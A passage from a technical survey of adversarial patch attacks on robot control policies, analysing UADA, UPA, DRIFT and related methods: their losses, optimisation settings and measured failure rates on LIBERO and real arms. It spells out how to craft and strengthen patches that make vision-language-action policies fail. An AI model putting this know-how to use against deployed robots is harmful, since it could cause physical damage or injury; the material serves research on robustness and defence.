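where $\boldsymbol\tau^*$ is a good action sequence, $\boldsymbol\epsilon_k$ the noise added to it and $\tilde I$ the altered image. At each update they pick one step $k$ at random and change the pixels so that the denoiser's estimate gets worse, which takes a single pass through the denoiser. For patches, $\boldsymbol\tau^*$ comes from the demonstrations, so the attack needs the correct actions for every frame, as UADA and UPA do.

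Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on a block-lifting task, altering the whole image and computing 50 updates for each new image. The direct attack took about 70 seconds per image, and the policy still completed every rollout. With a faster eight-step version of the denoising process, the direct attack took 6.5 seconds and the policy's success rate was 90 per cent. With the one-step loss, the attack took 1.8 seconds and the success rate was 62 per cent. They suspect that the direct attack did worse because the policy's random noise makes the final actions a poor optimisation target. The one-step loss also has a weakness, because it measures errors only on noisy versions of the correct actions, while a policy misled in its early denoising steps soon has a quite different sequence to denoise.

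### Whole-image perturbations and patches

The whole-image attack in that comparison changes every pixel by at most 3 per cent of the brightness range. The attacker can compute a new perturbation for each frame or add the same one to all frames. A transformer-based policy succeeded in 92 per cent of rollouts on the Can task, in which the arm moves a drinks can from one bin to another. Its success fell to 2 per cent with a new perturbation for each frame and to 10 per cent with a fixed one. A printed patch cannot change between frames, so Chen and colleagues tested only fixed patches.

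The four simulated tabletop tasks were Can, Lift (pick up a block), Square (put a square nut on a peg) and Tool Hang (assemble a small stand and hang a tool on it). For each task, they attacked two policies, one with a convolutional denoiser and one with a transformer. During optimisation, they pasted the patch into recorded side-camera frames with random shifts, rotations of up to 45 degrees and strong shear. For the first three tasks, the patch measured 17 by 17 pixels in an 84 by 84 image, or about 4 per cent of the area. For Tool Hang, they report a 50 by 50 pixel patch covering 4.3 per cent of the image, which fits a 240 by 240 image rather than the 84 by 84 they state.

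The test used a thin, 6 cm square object with the pattern on it, placed at random on the simulated table. In the Tool Hang task, the object stayed at the top left, where the camera could see it. The simulator rendered the patch in perspective in every camera view, which is a harder test than pasting it at fixed pixels. The results table gives success rates over 50 rollouts per condition.

| Task | Denoiser | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
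|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | Convolutional | 98% | 90% | 16% |
| Can | Transformer | 92% | 94% | 44% |
| Lift | Convolutional | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lift | Transformer | 100% | 90% | 82% |
| Square | Convolutional | 94% | 80% | 72% |
| Square | Transformer | 92% | 54% | 34% |
| Tool Hang | Convolutional | 80% | 56% | 48% |
| Tool Hang | Transformer | 86% | 12% | 2% |

The effect of optimisation is clear only on Can. Averaged over the eight policies, success fell from 93 per cent to 72 with a random patch and to 50 with an optimised one, so almost half of the fall came from having any patterned square on the table. For three policies, the optimised patch reduced success by only 8 points more than the random one. With 50 rollouts per condition, the uncertainty in such a difference is about 17 points either way.

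The published patches were also weaker than the method allows. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) tested the released patches over 200 rollouts per task and measured policy success rates of 17.5 per cent on Can and 68.0 per cent on Square, close to the original figures for the convolutional policies. New patches made with the published settings were about as strong. Jiang then raised only the step size, the amount by which each update changes a pixel, from 0.0001 to 0.005 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. Policy success fell to 2.5 per cent on Can and 47.5 per cent on Square. At the published step size, a pixel needs 10,000 updates in the same direction to go from black to white, so the original optimisation probably stopped well short of the best pattern. The high success rates that remained on Square are therefore weak evidence of the policy's robustness.

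### DRIFT and the flow-matching policies

The flow-matching policies π0 and π0.5 take $K=10$ equal steps, each of which adds a tenth of the network's velocity output $\mathbf v$ to the sequence:

$$\mathbf A_{k+1}=\mathbf A_k+\tfrac1K\,\mathbf v(\mathbf A_k,\mathbf o),$$

where $\mathbf o$ contains the images, the instruction and the robot's state. *RobustVLA* (2025) reports that π0 withstood increasing levels of noise better than π0-FAST, a version that outputs action tokens. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, argue that this robustness is largely illusory, because earlier attacks ignored the denoising steps.

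Their untargeted patch attacks the first step only. It maximises

$$\mathbb E\,\big\|\mathbf v(\mathbf A_0,\tilde{\mathbf o})-\mathbf v(\mathbf A_0,\mathbf o)\big\|^2,$$

the difference between the velocities with and without the patch, when the sequence $\mathbf A_0$ is still pure noise. An update needs no passes through the later steps and no correct action. Tae and Lee optimised each patch on 696 wrist-camera frames from LIBERO's Spatial suite and tested it on all four suites, with 100 rollouts per suite and three random seeds. The patch sat at the bottom centre of the wrist image, over the gripper. For π0 it measured 32 by 32 pixels, or 2 per cent of that image, and for π0.5 it measured 64 by 64.

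Without a patch, π0 succeeded in 95.0 per cent of rollouts and π0.5 in 97.3 per cent. The table gives the fall in success rate as a share of these rates.

| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| UADA, adapted to flow matching | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| EDPA, which disturbs image features | 25.3% (64 pixels) | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The random patch did little harm, so covering the gripper doesn't explain DRIFT's result. The comparison with UADA is less clear. Tae and Lee's version of UADA pushes the final action sequence away from the clean one, using gradients through all ten steps. Against π0.5 on the Spatial suite, it scored 34.7 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 46.2 between seeds. One patch that broke every task and two that broke 2 per cent each would give those figures, so the direct attack seems to work on π0.5 some of the time. All the methods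 also used the same step size, and Jiang's experiment shows how much that setting can matter.

Attacking several steps made the patch weaker than attacking only the first. On π0, the average score fell from 99.8 per cent for the first step to 77.5 for the first three and 79.7 for the first five. Tae and Lee attribute this to conflicting gradients. The pixel changes that most disturb the first step partly oppose those that most disturb the last (cosine similarity about −0.35), so they partly cancel when added. When they removed the conflicting components, a five-step attack rose from 77 to 100 per cent, but a ten-step attack rose only from 14.9 to 30.9. Chen and colleagues' attack may weaken in the same way because its loss uses steps from the whole chain, but Tae and Lee tested only flow-matching models.

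The failures were surprisingly uniform for an untargeted attack. In five episodes that Tae and Lee traced, the patched policy closed the gripper within the first seven control steps, whereas the unpatched policy closed it at around step 46, after reaching the bowl. The arm kept moving, but its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 cm. The early gripper closure helps explain why nearly every task on π0 failed even though NAD averaged only 8.5 per cent. A gripper that is already closed cannot pick anything up, but an error confined to the gripper can contribute at most one seventh, or 14.3 per cent, to an average over seven DoFs.

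Tae and Lee describe the patch as a sticker 2 to 3 cm wide, but they pasted it into the images in software. A real sticker on the gripper would at least move with the wrist camera, unlike a flat patch lying in the scene. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Patch* that the effect of a flat patch depends heavily on the viewing angle. With their patch, a wrist-camera policy trained to reach for an object failed in 77 per cent of trials when the camera saw the patch almost face-on, and in 44 per cent when it saw the patch at 70 to 90 degrees.

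DRIFT patches also transferred poorly between π0 and π0.5. At 64 pixels, a patch made on π0 cut π0.5's success by 8.9 per cent, and one made on π0.5 cut π0's by 24.7 per cent. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) has since used DRIFT as a baseline for patches optimised on another policy, FastWAM.

### Random starting noise

An attacker cannot know which noise the policy will start from, but the patched image influences every denoising step regardless. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, added one fixed whole-image perturbation to the inputs of five kinds of policy, with 150 rollouts for each. On Lift, the diffusion policy's success fell from 100 to 47 per cent, while that of a plain policy that computes its action in one pass fell from 97 to 7. The advantage disappeared on the harder tasks, where the diffusion policy fell from 97 per cent to 0 on Can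 and from 96 to 1 on Square. Random perturbations left it at 96 per cent or more on all three tasks.

Kalra and colleagues suggest that randomness in choosing actions may explain the better result on Lift. They also point out that a fixed perturbation acts the same way throughout the denoising chain and so shifts the actions consistently. The Lift result had a standard deviation of 34 points across seeds, and the task leaves more room for error than the other two.

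Adding denoising steps doesn't remove the disturbance a patch causes. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026), which used targeted patches, going from 3 to 20 steps left the shift in the actions almost unchanged, and optimising the patch over several draws of noise made a negligible difference. Tae and Lee showed π0 the patch at one early denoising step and clean images at all the others. The error in the velocity shrank at first and then grew about threefold.

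These results are consistent with *RobustVLA*'s finding about noise, since the random patch also barely affected π0 in Tae and Lee's tests. Resistance to random disturbances is poor evidence of resistance to optimised ones.

### Sequences of actions

Predicting several actions at once does not by itself protect a policy. *SilentDrift* (2026), which studies attacks planted during training, reports that errors within a sequence of actions build up uncorrected, roughly in proportion to its length. Replanning from the next image may not help much either, even without a patch. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected small errors into a policy's actions and found that neither finishing the sequence nor replanning reliably reduced them.

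Overlapping action sequences can help if the patch is visible only briefly. A policy that predicts 16 actions but replans after every two has seven or eight predictions for most moments, and some systems average them. Jiang points out that one bad prediction can pull this average arbitrarily far, and replaces it with the median, which stays within the range of the clean predictions as long as fewer than half are corrupted. In a test on the Can task that corrupted the images in short bursts, the median raised success from 33.5 to 67.5 per cent. If the patch stays in view, this guarantee ends at the fourth patched prediction out of eight, six control steps after the patch appears. Eight steps after that, all the predictions come from patched images, and if the patch has shifted them all by the same amount, comparing them cannot reveal the error. π0 lacks even this brief protection, because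 it discards its unused actions when it replans. According to Jiang, its developers had tried averaging overlapping sequences and found that it hurt performance.

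## The UADA attack on action values

If a policy outputs action tokens, as OpenVLA does, an attacker can read the probability of every bin at every step without working through a denoising chain. Wang and colleagues based their attacks on those probabilities. They adapted a standard attack on image classifiers, UMA, as a baseline and designed UADA to cause larger errors in the robot's movement. Their study first appeared in 2024 and was published at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2025.

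### Why cross-entropy suits robots poorly

For one DoF, let $p_k$ be the probability that OpenVLA gives to bin $k$, and let $c$ be the correct bin. The cross-entropy is $-\log p_c$. It is zero when the policy is certain of the correct bin, and it grows without limit as $p_c$ approaches zero. UMA maximises it, which is the same as minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\text{UMA}}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i\in I}\log p^{\,i}_{c}\Big],$$

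where $I$ is the set of attacked DoFs and the average runs over recorded frames.

This loss depends only on the probability of the correct bin, so a shift to the next bin, about 0.007 away, counts as much as a shift to the far end of the range. If a command of 1 moves the gripper 20 mm, a shift of one bin changes the movement by only 0.14 mm.

The gradient also favours near misses. OpenVLA computes a score for each bin, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A small UMA step applied directly to the scores would lower the correct bin's score and raise each other bin's score in proportion to that bin's probability. If four bins had probabilities 0.01, 0.04, 0.15 and 0.80, and the fourth were correct, the third bin's score would rise 15 times as much as the first's. A real attack changes pixels, which affect all the scores together, but the loss still favours wrong bins that are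 already likely.

### Deriving the loss

UADA replaces "anything but the correct bin" with a destination. For each attacked DoF, Wang and colleagues find the limit of the range that lies farthest from the correct value $y$:

$$y_{\text{adv}}=\begin{cases}y_{\max} & \text{if } |y_{\max}-y|\ge|y_{\min}-y|,\\ y_{\min} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The next step is to measure how close the policy's output is to that limit. OpenVLA carries out the most likely bin, and this choice jumps from bin to bin as the probabilities change, so it has no useful gradient. Wang and colleagues therefore take an average over all the bins. They give the $n$ bins evenly spaced labels, from $1/n$ for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and weight each label by its probability:

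$$y_{\text{soft}}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}p_k\,\frac{k}{n}.$$

They call this average the soft action. It changes smoothly with every probability, so it also changes smoothly with every pixel. UADA minimises the squared distance between the soft action and the farthest limit, with the limit written as a label on the same scale:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{UADA}}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i\in I}\big(y^{\,i}_{\text{soft}}-y^{\,i}_{\text{adv}}\big)^2\Big].$$

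With four bins, the labels are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If bin 4 is correct, the farthest label is 0.25. The table shows how the two attacks score four possible outputs. UMA maximizes cross-entropy, while UADA minimizes its loss.

| Probabilities of bins 1 to 4 | Cross-entropy | Soft action | UADA loss | Bin carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.563 | 4 (correct) |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | infinite | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
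| 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.425 | 0.031 | 1 |
| 0.45, 0, 0, 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.663 | 0.170 | 4 (correct) |

The second output fully satisfies UMA because the correct bin has zero probability, even though the arm is only one bin off. UADA's loss is still 0.25 for that output and falls to 0.031 for the third, which sends the arm to the far end of the range.

The last row shows a weakness of the soft action. The arm still makes the correct movement, but the loss is lower than for the second output, which causes a small error. Because of the averaging, a patch can therefore lower the loss by splitting the probability between two distant bins without changing what the robot does. The problem disappears only near the end of the optimisation, since the loss reaches zero only when all the probability is on the farthest bin.

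The effect on the gradient is easy to calculate. If $z_k$ is the score of bin $k$ and $y_k$ its label, a step that lowers the loss changes the score in proportion to

$$2\,(y_{\text{soft}}-y_{\text{adv}})\;p_k\;(y_{\text{soft}}-y_k).$$

When the farthest limit is the lowest bin, the attack raises the score of every bin below the soft action and lowers the score of every bin above it. With the probabilities 0.01, 0.04, 0.15 and 0.80, the third bin's score rises about 4 times as much as the first bin's, compared with 15 times under UMA. The factor $p_k$ still makes the scores of likely bins rise most at first, so the probability tends to move across the range in stages. If the policy is completely certain of the correct bin, the gradient is zero for both attacks.

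UADA's choice of limit works badly when the correct value is near the centre of the range. It aims at the bottom limit if the value is just above the centre and at the top limit if it is just below. Suppose frames are split evenly between these cases. A patch that pushed every action to the top would cause an error of about half the range in every frame, which is nearly the largest possible there. Its average loss would be about 0.5, because UADA aims at the bottom limit in half of the frames. A patch that left the actions near the centre would cause almost no error, yet its average loss would be lower, at about 0.25. On such frames the loss therefore penalizes a steady push in one direction, which is the kind of error that carries an arm farthest off course.

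UADA's loss is also closely related to NAD, which is the actual error divided by the largest possible error. When the policy is certain of one bin and errs towards the farthest limit, the loss is the square of the difference between these two errors. Lowering the loss therefore raises NAD almost by definition, so a higher NAD for UADA than for UMA mainly confirms that the optimisation worked.

### The optimisation loop

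UMA, UADA, UPA and the targeted attack TMA all use the same loop and differ only in the loss. The patch starts as random colours. In each iteration, the attacker takes six recorded frames with their instructions and correct actions, and updates the patch 50 times. Each of these updates, called inner steps, uses a new random shear and rotation. The full run has 2,000 iterations, or 100,000 updates.

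The inner steps are meant to make the updates steadier from one set of frames to the next. As Wang and colleagues increased the number of inner steps for UADA, NAD rose and then levelled off, while computing time kept growing. They chose 50 steps.

Wang and colleagues probably swapped the ranges for rotation and shear in their supplement. They give 30 for the shear and 0.2 for the rotation, but a shear factor of 30 would stretch a patch into a streak. A rotation of up to 30 degrees and a shear of up to 0.2 would make sense. Either way, the simulated tests don't measure whether these random transformations helped, because the team pasted the finished patch upright and at one fixed position per suite.

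The updates use the AdamW optimiser with an initial step size of 0.002 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. A pixel can go from black to white in roughly 500 updates in the same direction, so these patches could change far more during optimisation than the ones Chen and colleagues published for diffusion policies.

The patch covers 5 per cent of the image, a compromise between strength and visibility. Wang and colleagues tested sizes from 3 to 10 per cent only for TMA, where larger patches brought the policy's output closer to the attacker's target and made more rollouts fail. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) still describes UADA patches as highly noticeable. It reports that producing one patch for LIBERO's Spatial suite took about 15 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, with 16 frames per update. If that run also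 had 100,000 updates, each took about half a second.

### Results on OpenVLA

Wang and colleagues made one group of patches on the OpenVLA model fine-tuned for LIBERO's Long suite, using recordings from that suite, and the other on the original OpenVLA model, using BridgeData V2. They tested both groups on the four OpenVLA models fine-tuned for the LIBERO suites, with 500 rollouts per suite. The table gives failure rates in per cent. "Forward" means the loss covered only the first DoF, and "position" means it covered all three position DoFs.

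| Patch | Made on | Attacked DoFs | NAD | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 | 23.5 |
| Random noise | – | – | – | 28.8 | 14.8 | 21.0 | 48.4 | 28.3 |
| UMA | LIBERO | Forward | 14.1 | 100 | 99.0 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| UMA | LIBERO | Position | 11.4 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 100 | 99.5 |
| UADA | LIBERO | Forward | 21.0 | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
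| UADA | LIBERO | Position | 17.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| UMA | BridgeData V2 | Forward | 26.7 | 89.6 | 60.8 | 64.8 | 80.0 | 73.8 |
| UMA | BridgeData V2 | Position | 23.8 | 96.6 | 56.4 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 78.8 |
| UADA | BridgeData V2 | Forward | 32.6 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 92.6 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| UADA | BridgeData V2 | Position | 27.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Random noise in the same place raised the average failure rate by less than 5 points, so nearly all of the increase comes from the optimisation.

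The two attacks' patches made on LIBERO differ in NAD but hardly in failure rate. Wang and colleagues also plotted the gripper's path for the same trial under each patch, and the gripper strayed much farther with UADA.

UMA's success is hard to reconcile with the argument against cross-entropy. If UMA patches mainly shifted actions into neighbouring bins, they would not make almost every task fail. A NAD of 14.1 per cent is also far more than one bin. For a correct value of 0, it means an error of about 0.14, or 18 bins, some of which would occur without a patch. The loss does permit small shifts, as the argument says, but the finished patches cause much larger ones. This is probably because OpenVLA spreads its probability over several neighbouring bins. To make the correct bin very unlikely, a patch has to move the whole cluster a long way, and UMA keeps rewarding this because cross-entropy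 has no upper limit.

The patches made on BridgeData V2 are better evidence that UADA's loss is an improvement. The surrogate model used to make them was not fine-tuned on LIBERO, so the attack was harder and the failure rates were not all near 100 per cent. When the patches targeted forward movement, 96.8 per cent of rollouts failed under UADA and 73.8 per cent under UMA. When they targeted all three position DoFs, the rates were 100 and 78.8 per cent. The gap was largest on the Object suite, where the forward-movement patches caused failure rates of 98.8 per cent for UADA and 60.8 per cent for UMA.

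Wang and colleagues don't report how much results vary between patches made with the same loss, so it isn't certain that UADA is reliably stronger.

For both losses, attacking three DoFs gave a lower NAD than attacking one, but the arm did not necessarily move more accurately. UADA's LIBERO patches averaged 17.9 per cent across three DoFs, which adds up to more error than 21.0 per cent on one.

Lu and colleagues report the same results as success rates, including the same standard deviations between tasks. Their figures for these attacks are copied from the original results, so they don't independently confirm them.

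### Reruns by other teams

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the released implementation of UADA for *AttackVLA*, a benchmark of attacks on VLA models, and every OpenVLA rollout failed on all four suites. Their OpenVLA models also seem to have been more reliable before the attack than those Wang and colleagues tested. Only 15.6 per cent of Long rollouts failed under a weak attack that makes small changes to the whole image, whereas Wang and colleagues recorded 46.3 per cent with no attack. UADA's result on OpenVLA therefore doesn't depend on the policy already being close to failing.

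UADA was much weaker against SpatialVLA, another model that outputs binned actions. The average failure rate was 39.5 per cent, and most of the effect came from one suite.

| Attack on SpatialVLA | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to the whole image | 29.3% | 7.4% | 32.0% | 11.7% |
| UADA | 25.0% | 16.0% | 34.0% | 82.8% |

On the first three suites, UADA was at most 9 points more effective than the weak whole-image attack, and on Spatial it was less effective. One possible reason is that SpatialVLA divides its actions with an adaptive grid, while UADA's labels assume evenly spaced bins. The targeted attack TMA, which doesn't use these labels, did better, with an average failure rate of 54.7 per cent. Li and colleagues couldn't run UADA on π0-FAST because that model's tokens don't correspond to bins of single DoFs.

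Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, made UADA patches for two other policies, π0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA. Both output continuous actions, so the loss cannot average bin probabilities and has to act on the output differently. The team optimised one patch for each policy against forward movement and kept it in view throughout each rollout of the Long suite. π0.5's success rate fell from 54.4 to 12.4 per cent, and SmolVLA's from 41.4 to 1.8 per cent.

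For π0.5, this is a much larger drop than Tae and Lee measured with their adaptation of UADA, which reduced the policy's success rate by 30.5 per cent of its original value. The camera set-up may explain much of the difference. Horiba and colleagues trained their π0.5 to use only the main camera, so the patch was in the only image the policy received. Tae and Lee put their patch in the wrist camera's image.

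On OpenVLA, UADA and later attacks have similar failure rates. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found only marginal differences between UADA, UPA and the feature-based attack EDPA. *ExecGap* (2026) also reports similar failure rates for several attacks, and compares them by how the robot carries out the commands it receives.

### The test on a UR10e arm

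Wang and colleagues ran their real-world test on a UR10e industrial arm with a two-finger gripper and a single fixed webcam that gave an over-the-shoulder view. They placed a UADA patch in the scene without adapting it further to the real setting, and the robot failed in 43 per cent of 100 trials.

The main text mentions three tasks (grasping, placing and manipulating an object), but the supplement names four: putting a carrot on a plate, putting corn on a plate, putting a carrot into a bowl and turning a pot upright. Neither gives results for each task, so one or two sensitive tasks could account for most of the failures.

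The 43 per cent comes only from tasks that the robot completed without the patch. This selection is reasonable, because a patch can't break a task that already fails, but a policy that succeeds four times out of five will often pass this check and then fail a later run for reasons unrelated to the patch. The team reports no repeated runs without the patch on the selected tasks and no trial with a random printed pattern, so the share of failures not due to the optimised pattern is unknown. With 100 trials, the approximate 95 per cent interval around 43 per cent is 33 to 53 per cent.

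Even if the result is accurate, the effect is less than half of what the same team measured in simulation. One likely reason is that the random shears and rotations didn't make the patch robust to real lighting or printed colours.

### Redundant degrees of freedom

A movement that a task doesn't need should be a poor target for an attack. Wang and colleagues found an apparent case of this with TMA, which tries to hold the attacked degree of freedom at zero. The table gives average failure rates over the four suites, where the average without a patch was 23.5 per cent.

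| DoF that TMA tries to hold at zero | Patch made on LIBERO | Patch made on BridgeData V2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: position, x | 99.5% | 68.7% |
| 2: position, y | 99.8% | 84.2% |
| 3: position, z | 99.3% | 51.0% |
| 4: rotation about x | 67.6% | 58.6% |
| 5: rotation about y | 98.2% | 68.8% |
| 6: rotation about z | 93.2% | 51.2% |
| 7: gripper | 87.4% | 88.6% |

The DoF 4 patch stands out among the LIBERO patches. Wang and colleagues explain that the robot can pick up an object such as a bowl without rotating the gripper about the x-axis. They show a rollout in which the arm picks up a bowl and puts it down correctly despite the patch.

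The paper's results fit this explanation only partly. The example comes from the Spatial suite, where every task involves moving a bowl, and the DoF 4 patch made 94.0 per cent of rollouts in that suite fail. The low average came from the Object suite (37.4 per cent) and the Goal suite (51.2 per cent). With the BridgeData V2 patches, attacks on DoF 3 and DoF 6 caused fewer failures than the attack on DoF 4, even though a robot clearly needs DoF 3 to raise and lower the gripper.

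Wang and colleagues describe all three rotations as redundant in their example, but LIBERO patches aimed at the other two, DoFs 5 and 6, made more than 90 per cent of rollouts fail. Holding an unneeded rotation at zero can't cause those failures by itself, so the patches must also have disturbed other parts of the action. This is plausible because the loss doesn't restrict the DoFs that aren't under attack. All seven components depend on the same image features, and OpenVLA produces its tokens in sequence, so an error in one can affect those that follow.

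The finding also can't be applied directly to UADA. In a DoF that a task doesn't use, the correct value is close to zero, so TMA's target is close to what the policy would have output anyway. UADA would aim for one of the limits and rotate the gripper as far as the policy allows in a single step. That could easily make a grasp fail, even in a task that needs no rotation. Wang and colleagues report UADA results only for position DoFs, so its effect on an unused rotation DoF is untested.

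Another TMA experiment is relevant to UADA's assumption that larger actions do more harm. Wang and colleagues gave TMA different fixed targets for forward movement and measured the average task failure rate under the resulting LIBERO patches.

| Target for forward movement | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 74.2% | 87.8% | 99.5% | 82.5% | 78.4% |

Among fixed targets, aiming at a limit caused the fewest failures and aiming for no movement caused the most. UADA also aims at the limits, yet its forward patch made 99.8 per cent of rollouts fail. One difference is that UADA chooses the limit according to the correct action. When the arm should be moving quickly backwards, a fixed target of −1 does little harm, but UADA would aim at +1. The two attacks also use different losses, so the experiment can't show how much the choice of limit matters.

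### Patches that resemble robot parts

Wang and colleagues report that some of the finished patches strikingly resemble the joints of a robotic arm, although the patches started as random colours and nothing in the losses refers to a robot's appearance. They suggest that the training data is the cause. VLA models learn from a small range of robots seen from a few camera positions, so they may come to rely heavily on how the training robot looks, and a patch can exploit this by imitating that robot. The team therefore recommends training the policies on scenes in which several robots interact.

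Lu and colleagues observed that UADA patches resembled the gripper whether the frames came from simulation or real recordings, and they interpret this as overfitting to the surrogate. A pattern tied to one robot's appearance should work less well on other policies. Lu and colleagues optimised their own patches on image features, and these transfer better and don't resemble objects. But the two methods differ in much more than the appearance of the patches, so the better transfer can't be attributed to appearance alone.

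The two readings are compatible, since a patch could exploit a real bias in one policy and fail on another that doesn't share it. Neither easily explains one result, however. UADA patches made on BridgeData V2, where the robot is a WidowX arm, caused between 96.8 and 100 per cent of LIBERO rollouts to fail, even though LIBERO simulates a Franka arm, which looks quite different. If resemblance to a gripper matters, either a rough resemblance is enough or the policy still reacts to the robot from its earlier training. The second explanation is possible because the fine-tuned LIBERO models all started from the OpenVLA model on which Wang and colleagues made these patches.

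Both teams reached their interpretations by looking at the patches. Horiba and colleagues provide something closer to a test by comparing their UADA patch with an ordinary, unoptimised picture of a robot gripper, inserted into the images that π0.5 received. Each disturbance lasted ten frames and occurred three or ten times per rollout. The table gives success rates over 500 rollouts; the rate without a disturbance was 54.4 per cent.

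| Inserted image | Three times per rollout | Ten times per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised UADA patch | 46.8% | 26.0% |
| Ordinary picture of a gripper | 30.4% | 4.4% |

The picture did more damage than the optimised patch. A simple explanation is that the policy identifies the picture as its own gripper and gets the gripper's position wrong, which would support Wang and colleagues' idea of a bias towards the robot's appearance. It would also mean that an attacker without access to the model or the computing power to optimise a patch could do better than UADA, at least against this policy.

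However, Horiba and colleagues didn't compare the gripper picture with a picture of something else, and other pictures can also do harm. In tests by Han and colleagues, an unoptimised picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 16 percentage points. The UADA patch for π0.5 may also have been weak, since the attack was designed for binned actions.

Another result from Horiba and colleagues suggests that UADA patches don't affect π0.5 simply by looking like a gripper. They trained a small classifier to recognise from the policy's internal activity whether a UADA patch was in view. It also responded to every frame with a random-noise patch, but to only 5.7 per cent of frames with a white patch and 2.2 per cent of those with a black one. A classifier trained on the gripper picture responded to only 19.7 per cent of the noise frames. In π0.5's internal activity, the UADA patch therefore seems to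 have more in common with noise than the gripper picture does.

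## The UPA attack on movement direction

UADA treats each degree of freedom separately. For UPA, Wang and colleagues treated the three position changes as a single movement in space and tried to turn it away from the correct direction. UPA uses the same optimisation loop as UADA, with a different loss.

### The loss

Let $\mathbf y$ be the correct movement, a vector of the three position changes, and $\hat{\mathbf y}$ the movement the policy outputs when it sees the patch. Wang and colleagues minimise

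$$\mathcal L_{\text{UPA}}=\mathbb E\left[\alpha\,\frac{\hat{\mathbf y}\cdot\mathbf y}{\|\hat{\mathbf y}\|\,\|\mathbf y\|}+\beta\,\frac{1}{\|\hat{\mathbf y}-\mathbf y\|}\right].$$

The fraction after $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between the two movements. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The term after $\beta$ shrinks as the two movements get farther apart. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.8 and $\beta$ to 0.2.

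Suppose every DoF runs from −1 to 1 and the correct movement is (1, 0, 0), straight ahead at full size. The table shows the loss for five possible outputs, with the NAD for comparison.

| Output | Cosine | Distance | UPA loss | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0): ahead at half size | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 8% |
| (0, 1, 0): sideways | 0 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 50% |
| (−0.1, 0, 0): slightly backwards | −1 | 1.1 | −0.62 | 18% |
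| (−1, 0, 0): backwards at full size | −1 | 2 | −0.7 | 33% |
| (−1, 1, 1): every DoF at its farthest limit | −0.58 | 2.45 | −0.38 | 100% |

The last output is the best possible one for UADA, but its UPA score is worse than that of a straight reversal because the sideways and upward parts reduce the angle from 180 to about 125 degrees. The size of a reversed movement has little effect on the UPA score. A reversal at a tenth of full size scores −0.62, almost as good as the −0.7 for a full reversal.

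### How the two terms interact

The gradient of the cosine term with respect to the output has magnitude $\alpha\sin\theta/\|\hat{\mathbf y}\|$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions, so it is zero when they coincide. An unpatched policy is usually close to the correct direction, so the cosine term alone would give the optimisation a very small gradient at the start.

The distance term starts the deviation by pushing the output directly away from the correct movement. Its slope has magnitude $\beta/d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the two movements. With $\beta=0.2$, the slope is 20 at a distance of 0.1, but only 0.2 at a distance of 1 and 0.05 at a distance of 2. If the output is the correct forward movement plus a growing sideways error, the distance term has the steeper slope until the error reaches about 0.73, or an angle of 36 degrees, after which the cosine term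 causes most of the turning.

The distance term only enlarges the existing error, so it doesn't always push in a useful direction. If the correct movement is (0.5, 0, 0) and the policy outputs (0.6, 0, 0), the term pushes the arm farther forward, and the cosine can't turn it because its gradient is zero there. In practice, the other two components are rarely exactly right, so there is usually some sideways error for the cosine to act on.

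The loss is averaged over frames, and the frames with the smallest errors dominate it. A frame in which the output is only 0.02 from the correct movement contributes 10 to the distance term, while turning a frame from fully correct direction to fully reversed lowers the cosine term by only 1.6. A patch can therefore lower the loss a great deal by making tiny errors slightly larger. Wang and colleagues expected the distance term to intensify the deviations. According to the formula, it does so for small deviations, but the effect fades as they grow.

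### Getting a gradient through the action bins

The UPA loss is computed from a movement vector, but OpenVLA outputs probabilities for bins. For UADA, Wang and colleagues convert these probabilities into a soft action, the probability-weighted average of the bins. They describe no such step for UPA. UPA most likely uses the same kind of average for each position DoF, but this is an inference.

If so, the bins need signed values. UADA's labels run from just above 0 to 1, and two vectors with only positive components can never be more than 90 degrees apart, so a UPA loss based on those labels could not represent a reversed movement.

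Normalised action values would solve this but introduce a distortion. OpenVLA's developers scaled each DoF so that 0 is the middle of its usual range, which may not correspond to zero movement. If forward movement ranges from −10 to 30 mm, for example, a step of 20 mm has the normalised value 0.5. Its opposite, −0.5, corresponds to 0 mm, so an apparent reversal would only stop the arm. Wang and colleagues mention scaling and normalisation as preprocessing but don't say whether they convert the values back before computing the angle.

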